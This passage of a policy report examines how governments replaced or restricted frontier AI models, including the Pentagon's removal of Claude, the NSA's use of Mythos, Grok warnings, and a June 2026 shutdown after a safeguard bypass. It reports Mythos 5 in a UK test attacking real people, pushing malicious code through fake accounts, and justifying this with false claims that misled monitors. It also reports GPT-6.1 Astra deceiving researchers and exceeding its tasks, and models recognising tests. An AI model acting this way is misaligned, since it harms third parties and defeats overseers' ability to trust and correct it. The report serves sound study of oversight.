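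Maven seems to have moved off Claude earlier than the rest. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but he had reason to describe the exit as quick and easy, because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and was waiting for a court ruling on the ban.

On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Maven was among them, its move began in mid-April at the earliest. Michael said in September that Maven had moved "months ago," which suggests the move finished by about July. On his account, Maven took between seven weeks and about four and a half months from the order, compared with about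 seven months for the department as a whole.

### Why the work took months

Replacing the model itself is quick. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Programs send a language model text and get text back, so engineers can often switch a program to a different model without rewriting it. With Microsoft's office software, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture expected to spend years moving its data.

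The replacement first has to pass the Pentagon's security reviews, though, and Kahn called software changes there "excruciating". Even installing Microsoft Office, she said, "takes months and months and months". OpenAI had a deal in February, and by June the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. But in June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on those networks, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

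Approval for unclassified work was slow too. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing. That was about six months after OpenAI announced its deal. Classified and unclassified networks have different requirements, so this doesn't measure how long the classified approvals took, but it shows that the process was slow even when both the Pentagon and the vendor were willing.

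Staff also had to disconnect Claude from each program that used it, one at a time. The heaviest users had the most to rebuild because they had designed their own workflows around the model. Instructions that produce a good summary from one model may produce a worse one from another, so someone has to retest them.

People's habits may have taken longer to change. Users of Claude had learned by trial and error which requests it handled badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the first months after the switch, when users would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Her warning dates from March, so it is a prediction rather than a finding. If she was right, changing models made errors more likely for a while, even if the new model was just as good. This would raise *q*,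 the risk of the replacement in the earlier rule for leaving a vendor, during that period.

Michael said the new models were better, and that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. If so, the Pentagon lost little or no capability by dropping Claude, and *V* was close to zero or even negative. But he cited no tests, and he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the military's existing version of Claude, which may have been old.

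One US official, however, told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference had little to do with the choice of model. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, did not let users build agents, connect the models to other software or use them inside email. Adding Claude to the platform would not have fixed any of these problems.

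Contractors had perhaps the hardest task, because they had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said a contractor might also struggle to show that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

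The Pentagon relied on contractors to certify their own compliance through an online form hosted by Microsoft. A contractor could honestly certify compliance and still be wrong, so it is less certain that Claude is gone from contractors' systems than from the Pentagon's own networks.

Hegseth's first announcement would have made the task far larger. He barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have covered Amazon, which had helped bring Claude to the classified networks. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, so companies could keep using Claude for civilian customers.

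The removal succeeded partly because Trump and Hegseth took the decision away from the units that used Claude. After the first few weeks, a civilian agency could decide for itself to keep using Orion, but a Pentagon office that valued Claude had to stop using it or ask Davies for an exemption. The Pentagon has not published the cost of the move, so it is impossible to say whether the benefits justified it.

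### Exemptions and use in the Iran war

Davies's March 6 memo allowed units to keep using Anthropic's products after the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The activity had to be critical to a mission, directly support national security operations, and have no viable alternative. The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. It is not publicly known how many units applied or how many she exempted.

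This exemption makes sense in a dispute over contract terms. It would be more dangerous if officials doubted the model's safety, because the missions that most need a model may also be the ones where it could do the most harm. In the earlier invented example, moving cost $200 million and was worthwhile if the risk was above 3%. Suppose that in a critical mission moving still costs $200 million, but the lost capability and the loss from a failure are both ten times as large, at $1 billion and $100 billion. The threshold falls to $1.2 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1.2%, so the agency should leave at a lower level of risk even though it would give up more by leaving.

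Davies's memo told officials to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. It also allowed exemptions for missions that could not do without the model, so a nuclear system with no replacement would have fallen under both provisions.

The military used Claude in the war on Iran after the ban. In early March, sources confirmed this to CBS News, and Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude was part of Maven, which was providing targeting information for the campaign. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said AI was doing work that had once taken days of analysis, with a human still involved. He was describing AI in general, so his figures don't show how much of this work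 Claude did.

Using Claude in the war did not necessarily require an exemption, because the phase-out already allowed six months of use. Officials evidently thought losing the model mid-campaign would be worse than keeping it for a while. Keeping it was easier to accept because they objected to Anthropic's terms. If they had suspected that Claude was distorting its summaries of intelligence, six more months of use could have been disastrous.

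The 220 days therefore measure how long the Pentagon took to replace Claude, not how fast it could have stopped using it. CISA gave civilian agencies less than a day to disconnect Orion, and the Pentagon could presumably have switched off its main installations of Claude quickly too if it had been willing to have analysts do the work by hand. It did not try, so nobody knows how much disruption that would have caused.

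### The NSA's use of Mythos

Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, while other parts of the Defense Department were removing Claude. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. One of the sources said other parts of the department were also using it.

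It was unclear what the NSA did with Mythos. Most of the other organisations used it to search their own systems for security flaws. The NSA had an obvious reason to want the same help, and it could not easily get an equivalent elsewhere if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic believed. Meanwhile, government lawyers were arguing in court that using Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios found that some officials in the administration insisted Anthropic could not be trusted, while others wanted the dispute to end so that they could use its products.

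Parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June because Anthropic shut off its newest models for all customers. The company did so in response to a separate government order to keep those models from foreign nationals, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The NSA may still have been able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of the two people who described the situation said some of the agency's analysts learned of the cut-off on a Friday.

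More than three months after Hegseth's ban, the NSA was still using Anthropic's technology and had received a newer model. This is stronger evidence of dependence than the delays elsewhere in the Pentagon, which may just reflect slow paperwork. An agency that takes on a new product from a banned supplier must want it badly. However, the evidence comes from a few anonymous sources, who did not say how much of the NSA's work relied on Mythos.

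It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's October statement covered the NSA. If the agency kept an earlier version of Mythos under a waiver, the Pentagon had removed Claude from most of its work but had not completely stopped using Anthropic's models.

### The response to reliance on one model

Michael thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. He argued that the leading company can change every month or even every week, so the military could have been stuck with a model that had fallen behind. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, and it applies equally if a model turns out to be unsafe.

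In June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), ordering national security agencies to bring in advanced AI models quickly from multiple vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* blamed the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The White House budget office's 2025 rules for AI contracts included protections against vendor lock-in but did not cover national security systems, and the memorandum also dealt with that gap.

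Having several approved models would remove one of the longest delays in the Claude case, the wait for a replacement to pass security review. It would do less about the other delays, because staff who had built their work around one model would still have to rebuild it, and contractors would still have to find hidden uses. An agency would benefit most if some staff regularly used a second model, because they would already know its weaknesses when the agency had to remove the first.

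Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, though the order allows limited waivers. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the waivers would cover cases like the NSA's use of Mythos. Being able to end contracts easily would help agencies drop unsafe models. But the order targets companies that impose limits, and a company worried about losing its contracts might be less willing to warn the government against a dangerous use.

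Another part of the memorandum responds to the fear that a supplier could switch off a model during a military operation. It requires agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system without prior approval if troops depend on it. This makes the military less vulnerable to its suppliers, but it could slow down repairs. CrowdStrike didn't need permission to withdraw its faulty file in 2024, whereas an AI company that found a serious flaw in a military model might have to wait for approval before withdrawing it.

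The effect of this will depend on individual contracts. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist, thought the government was trying to solve a wider problem of "dependency on single suppliers", and that it clearly wanted to be able to drop contractors and subcontractors more easily. She was still waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause".

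## What governments did when a model's safety was questioned

The Pentagon removed Claude because of Anthropic's terms, but officials have also had reason to doubt models themselves. Some doubts concerned a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping people do harm. Others concerned misalignment, which is harder for an agency to guard against because it has less control over what a misaligned model does unasked than over what its staff ask a model to do.

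### Warnings about Grok

In November 2024 the NSA carried out a classified review of several language models, including Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The review found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude, according to people familiar with it cited in the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to use Grok because it was concerned about weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find weaknesses.

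The government changed course in 2025. In July the same Pentagon office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August more than 30 consumer groups asked the White House budget office to block Grok, arguing that it did not meet the administration's own requirement that federal AI be neutral. In September GSA offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents per organisation, according to Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business*. The price lasted 18 months, longer than in any of GSA's earlier AI agreements.

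Officials kept raising concerns after these deals. A GSA team that studies AI sent the agency's leaders a report on Grok's safety failures, which the team thought reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance", meaning that Grok went along with harmful requests too readily without extra filters. The Pentagon's responsible AI team circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, left in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

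The Pentagon had nevertheless reached a deal by February 23, 2026, to use Grok on classified systems, about 15 months after the NSA's review. The Wall Street Journal reported the warnings on February 27, the day Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the newspaper that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would soon put Grok on GenAI.mil. His statement, as quoted, did not address the warnings. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing service, said the agency had rigorously evaluated xAI's models and followed its established procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond.

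Parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok because of the NSA's conclusion. GSA, which had negotiated Grok's price for the whole government, kept it off USAi, a site where federal employees can try different models. GSA officials added xAI's logo to the site as instructed, but in late February the site still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

A likely reason for the classified deal is that the Pentagon wanted another supplier while it was quarrelling with Anthropic, and xAI had agreed to let the military use its model for all lawful purposes. Some officials also found Grok useful for imitating an adversary in war games. Lock-in can't explain the deal, because the Pentagon had no classified work running on Grok beforehand.

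Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the Pentagon was reckless, because the NSA has not published its review and most of the other evidence comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon was still testing xAI's models on classified networks in June, so the deal did not put Grok into immediate use, and those tests may have dealt with some of the concerns. In a letter of March 15, Senator Warren's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what testing it had done and whether it had made xAI fix the problems the NSA and GSA had found. These were the right questions, particularly about data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Government reviewers thought Grok was more vulnerable to this than other models, and keeping a model on an isolated network does not undo it.

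### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government moved much faster against Anthropic that June. On Tuesday, June 9, the company released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. By Friday evening, Anthropic was shutting off both versions.

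Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After the US government learned of their report, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

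Anthropic obeyed but objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

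If Anthropic's account is right, the shutdown added little security, because anyone could have got the same help from models that stayed online. But officials probably did not know this on June 12. There is a case for stopping a model first and checking afterwards, as with CISA's order to disconnect Orion. The lack of explanation is harder to defend, since Anthropic needed the details to fix the problem.

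Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26, after 14 days, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to:

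- give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about significant ways round the safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Some of the commitments continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it is unclear how much officials gained from the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

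The government was acting as a regulator, not as a customer. Anthropic and its users were affected most, though users could still use the company's older models, which the order did not affect. Some NSA analysts also lost access, but only as a side effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that the government can get a model taken offline within hours, but weak evidence that an agency would give up a model it relied on.

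OpenAI was also asked, apparently by the administration, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### The July 2026 UK test

Less than four weeks after Fable 5 returned, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found stronger evidence of a problem with the underlying model. AISI was giving seven frontier models a simulated network to break into. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces these 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in one of its 35 runs.

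In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI had made this behaviour more likely. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve as intended. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed, and nobody had told it to deceive people in any run.

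The actions began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed them on July 28. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, but later ran Mythos 5 again in simulated environments. In their accounts of the incident, AISI and Anthropic describe no other change in how a government body used the models. The pause caused fairly little disruption because AISI uses models for research and no public service depended on them.

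Other agencies may have restricted Mythos 5 without announcing it. The Pentagon was already removing Anthropic's products for its own reasons. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI" on September 30. Its witnesses included Chris Painter, president of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), dealt with a separate incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and with patterns across the industry.

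An agency could reasonably have kept using the model after the test. AISI said the configurations it tested were not commercially available, and that there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. This is more reassuring for users of Fable 5 than for organisations that use Mythos 5 for security work, because Mythos 5 has fewer filters.

AISI's follow-up research gave agencies more reason to worry. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. When the summary also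 contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

But when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. An agency that questioned the model before approving it could have got all the right answers and still learned little about how it would behave during a long task.

Switching to another model might not have helped much either, because an agency would have struggled to find one that was clearly safer. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often went ahead with attacks that, according to their own output, would cause real harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it treated the scenario as a possible test.

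### How uncertain the evidence is

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incident partly on the model's willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and said it had described this tendency in earlier documents about its models. An agency could have read about the tendency before the test, but would not have known how much risk it added.

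On August 14, Anthropic raised its own published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's report covered the period up to July 15, ten days before Mythos 5 began acting against outsiders in the UK test.

METR reviewed this rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples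 that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, AI speeding up AI research, with far more access to the company's data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

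These reviews would be of limited help to an official deciding whether to keep a model. The earlier rule for leaving a vendor requires a numerical probability, but the reviews give only a rating of "low". The rating also concerns catastrophes, whereas an agency might want to drop a model for much less, such as distorting intelligence summaries. And if the main reason for confidence is the model's limited capability, that reason wouldn't apply to a more capable model.

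Better tests may not be available soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Monitoring can also fail. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on bad evidence, that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this kind of justification can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning to check whether its actions are acceptable.

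### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted on imperfect tests of this kind in September 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model was supposed to handle more complex work with less human help.

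*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. These faults would have been more dangerous if the model had had more independence.

OpenAI lost some sales and time by shelving the model, but no customer had to replace anything. GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier that month, was still available, and OpenAI released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government that found the same faults a year after adopting a model would have had a much harder choice.

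In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. Jackson has a point, because the outcome depended on OpenAI choosing to run the tests, setting its own standard and sticking to it while its competitors kept releasing models. An agency that buys from OpenAI has no assurance that the company would do the same next time.

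### Whether action came more readily before wide use

| Case | How widely people used the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | On offer to all agencies, but not yet on classified networks | The Pentagon agreed to classified use despite the warnings, while some offices held back |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both were three days old; Fable 5 was open to the public | A US order led Anthropic to shut off both, for between 14 and 19 days |
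| Mythos 5, UK test | Seven weeks old, with a small group of trusted users | AISI cut its own access to the most capable models for a time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased | OpenAI shelved it |

The two cases in which customers could not get a model at all came before its release or within days of it. This fits the idea that stopping a model is easier before people have built their work around it. Officials must also want to stop it, however. The Pentagon could have kept Grok off classified networks without disrupting any work there, but went ahead anyway.

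The cases also differ in where the warnings came from. AISI and OpenAI both stopped quickly after running tests that worried them. The NSA, the Pentagon's own responsible AI team and others warned the Pentagon about Grok, but it didn't stop. People may find it easier to act on tests they ran themselves, although the June order is a counterexample, because the government acted on Amazon's research.

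Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose two cases were early, two were late, and officials stopped the model in two of the four. If timing made no difference, both stops would still fall among the early cases one time in six. All four cases also reached the news, and the public may never hear about an office that quietly declines a model. The Pentagon's earlier refusal of Grok became known only because people talked to a reporter.

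In none of the four did a government find signs of misalignment in a model that its own agencies depended on for daily work.

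## Whether the record of software vendors predicts the handling of AI models

Agencies kept SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike after failures that nobody disputed, so it seems likely that they would also keep an AI model that experts merely doubted. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agencies kept major software vendors after proven failures.
2. They did so because leaving was expensive, the vendors supplied the remedy, and penalties were weak.
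3. The same forces act on frontier models.
4. Doubt about a model is weaker ground for removal than a proven failure.
5. Agencies would therefore probably keep a model whose safety was in doubt.

ProPublica made the most direct comparison in April 2026, when it compared the government's near-free AI deals to Microsoft's free security upgrade and told agencies to be "wary of freebies". Goodwin and Salem (2026) argued in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that the government would have been "ill-positioned to respond" if Claude really had been a security risk. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz on the June 2026 memorandum. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" frontier AI.

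divergentcompute takes the opposite view in *Swappable*, a newsletter with an investor's perspective, arguing that the government treats models as replaceable components and keeps renewing the platforms they plug into.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise, that governments keep relying on a supplier after a major security failure, is true of the three vendors but not of suppliers in general. OPM dropped USIS and the Dutch government dropped DigiNotar. Nobody has counted how often governments drop suppliers after such failures.

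The second premise fits Microsoft best, since FedRAMP's reviewers cited disruption to agencies as a reason for approving GCC High. SolarWinds's customers probably could have left, and keeping CrowdStrike would have been reasonable even if leaving had been easy. All three vendors supplied the remedy. Weak penalties gave vendors little to fear, but they explain less about why agencies stayed, because an agency can keep buying from a company that has paid a large fine.

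The evidence for the third premise is mixed. The NSA took a newer Anthropic model while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude, which looks like dependence on the vendor. But the Pentagon finished the removal in about seven months, whereas the Department of Agriculture expected replacing its Microsoft software to take at least three years.

The fourth premise has exceptions, because governments have sometimes acted on doubt alone, as they did with Kaspersky's products and Fable 5. In both cases, the officials who gave the order did not have to replace the product themselves. Doubt is probably a much weaker reason to act when the office making the decision uses the product every day, so the conclusion applies mainly to those offices.

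### Near-free offers to agencies

A few weeks before its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, GSA offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT cost agencies the same, Gemini 47 cents and Grok 42 cents. GSA told the Washington Examiner (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*) that the normal government price of ChatGPT Enterprise was $191 per user per year. At that price, an agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000 a year instead of $1.

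By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) found that in some cases vendors had introduced AI to the agencies.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told an audience in August that people get used to a tool and don't want to switch, even though these deals may not technically tie an agency to one product. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with all her projects in it. She also thinks agencies lose their bargaining power once the trial ends, so they should agree at the start on the later price and the terms for leaving.

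Staff habits could also undermine an agency's decision to remove a model. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency banned a popular model because it was unsafe, some staff might keep using it on personal accounts, where the agency could not monitor it.

The first trials have turned into paid use. GSA's new agreement with OpenAI gives agencies half off tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. It starts on October 1, 2026, lasts 27 months and has no minimum order. GSA's price list *Buy SI*, updated on November 25, lists Claude at 40% off until January 2029. SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new term for AI. Gemini and Grok will still cost pennies until early 2027.

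Like Microsoft's free upgrade, these offers start with a low price, and the full cost becomes clear only after staff depend on the product. But Microsoft's salespeople encouraged agencies to drop competing products, whereas agencies could take several of the AI offers at once. An agency that pays by the token can also stop without breaking a contract. GSA defends the deals as a way for agencies to try new technology before a lengthy purchase, and that defence is stronger for AI than it would have been for Microsoft's upgrade.

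Paying by the token, though, gives the vendor a good reason to encourage deep integration, because it earns more each time an agency adds its model to another task. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly.

The same price list is also evidence that a removal may not last. It offers Claude to all federal agencies, nine months after Trump told the whole government to stop using it.

### What makes a model easier to remove

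Good substitutes exist for most uses of AI, and many people already use more than one AI platform. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey of 170 active users, who had used an average of 2.83 platforms in the previous six months. Only 17.6% had used just one. By contrast, few office workers use three email systems. However, the survey respondents were choosing for themselves, and federal employees can officially use only what their agency has approved.

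Replacing the model inside a program can also be easy. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes "routing" software that sits between a company's programs and the models and lets the company send its requests to a different supplier. The paper predicts that such software will reduce switching costs over time, except where a company has designed a product around one model's particular features.

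Maven is divergentcompute's main example because the Pentagon banned Claude, the model inside it, but kept the platform. Federal spending commitments to Palantir, which makes Maven, reached a record $629.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, three times the figure a year earlier. The figures show that the government could reject a model without giving up the software around it, but not that the ban helped Palantir, because, as the newsletter acknowledges, the growth began before the ban.

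Moving to a new system may become cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to convert data formats, test connections and manage a whole migration. If so, the labour of moving will no longer keep customers locked in, though some will remain so because their data can't be exported or other organisations refuse to move. This would greatly reduce an estimate like the Department of Agriculture's, which assumed hundreds of technicians. An official would still have to authorise the new system, and might hesitate if the agent that did the work ran on the model under suspicion.

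AI companies also replace their models quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. An agency that wants the latest version has to retest its instructions and safeguards each time, so even if it stays with the same company, it already does part of the work of switching.

But the frequent replacement of AI models also gives officials an excuse to wait. If a new version is due in two months, removing the current model may seem pointless. The new version could have the same fault, however, if the company's training methods caused it.

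### What makes a model harder to remove

A chatbot is much easier to replace than an agent that carries out a task from start to finish. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, found that customers were moving from single questions to agents that plan and act in many steps. Customers who found a model that suited a demanding task tended to keep using that model because they built their workflows and habits around it.

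Price differences on the same marketplace support the same conclusion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, which only their developers can distribute, handled about 80% of the text in mid-2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that achieved roughly 90% of their performance. The paper attributes the premium partly to the cost of migration, which it calls significant but "not insurmountable". Customers may also have thought the extra performance was worth the money, particularly for difficult work.

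Goodwin and Salem point out that Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies use widely. Programmers also use it to write code, and nobody can reliably identify that code afterwards. The difficulty of identifying it hardly mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because code that Claude had already written would keep working. But if officials suspected that a model had deliberately put weaknesses into its code, they would have to worry about everything it had written. They would have to do more than switch the model off, just as agencies that disconnected Orion still had to search their networks for intruders.

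A model that is well ahead of its rivals is harder to give up, as the NSA's use of Mythos suggests. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. His question is fair in a dispute over contract terms, but it has less force if the model is unsafe, because greater capability could also make a failure worse.

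Officials would also struggle to find out whether the doubt was justified. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". When Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about automated research in February 2026, METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion, and neither organisation had a test that could settle the disagreement.

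AI models can recognise when they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% after further training. A model may therefore pass a test only because it recognised it, and a critic could dismiss a reassuring result on that ground. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some bad results also occur because the model behaves as the researchers seem to expect, and a vendor could use this argument to dismiss a worrying test.

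AI models may be getting harder to oversee. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra outperformed earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring.

### Whether rivals share the flaw

An agency gains little by switching if the new model has the same fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

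Models may share faults because developers train them on similar data, or on each other's output. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Qwen and Llama, which other companies developed. According to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), people have also retrained open models from five developers on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A weakness in the original model can pass unnoticed to models trained on its output. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting suppliers can overstate how different their models are.

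*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can change drastically depending on how often researchers assume independent models would agree. These studies also mostly concern wrong answers and security weaknesses, not harmful aims. The UK test is more relevant because six of the seven models in AISI's follow-up comparison often went ahead with attacks they recognised as harmful.

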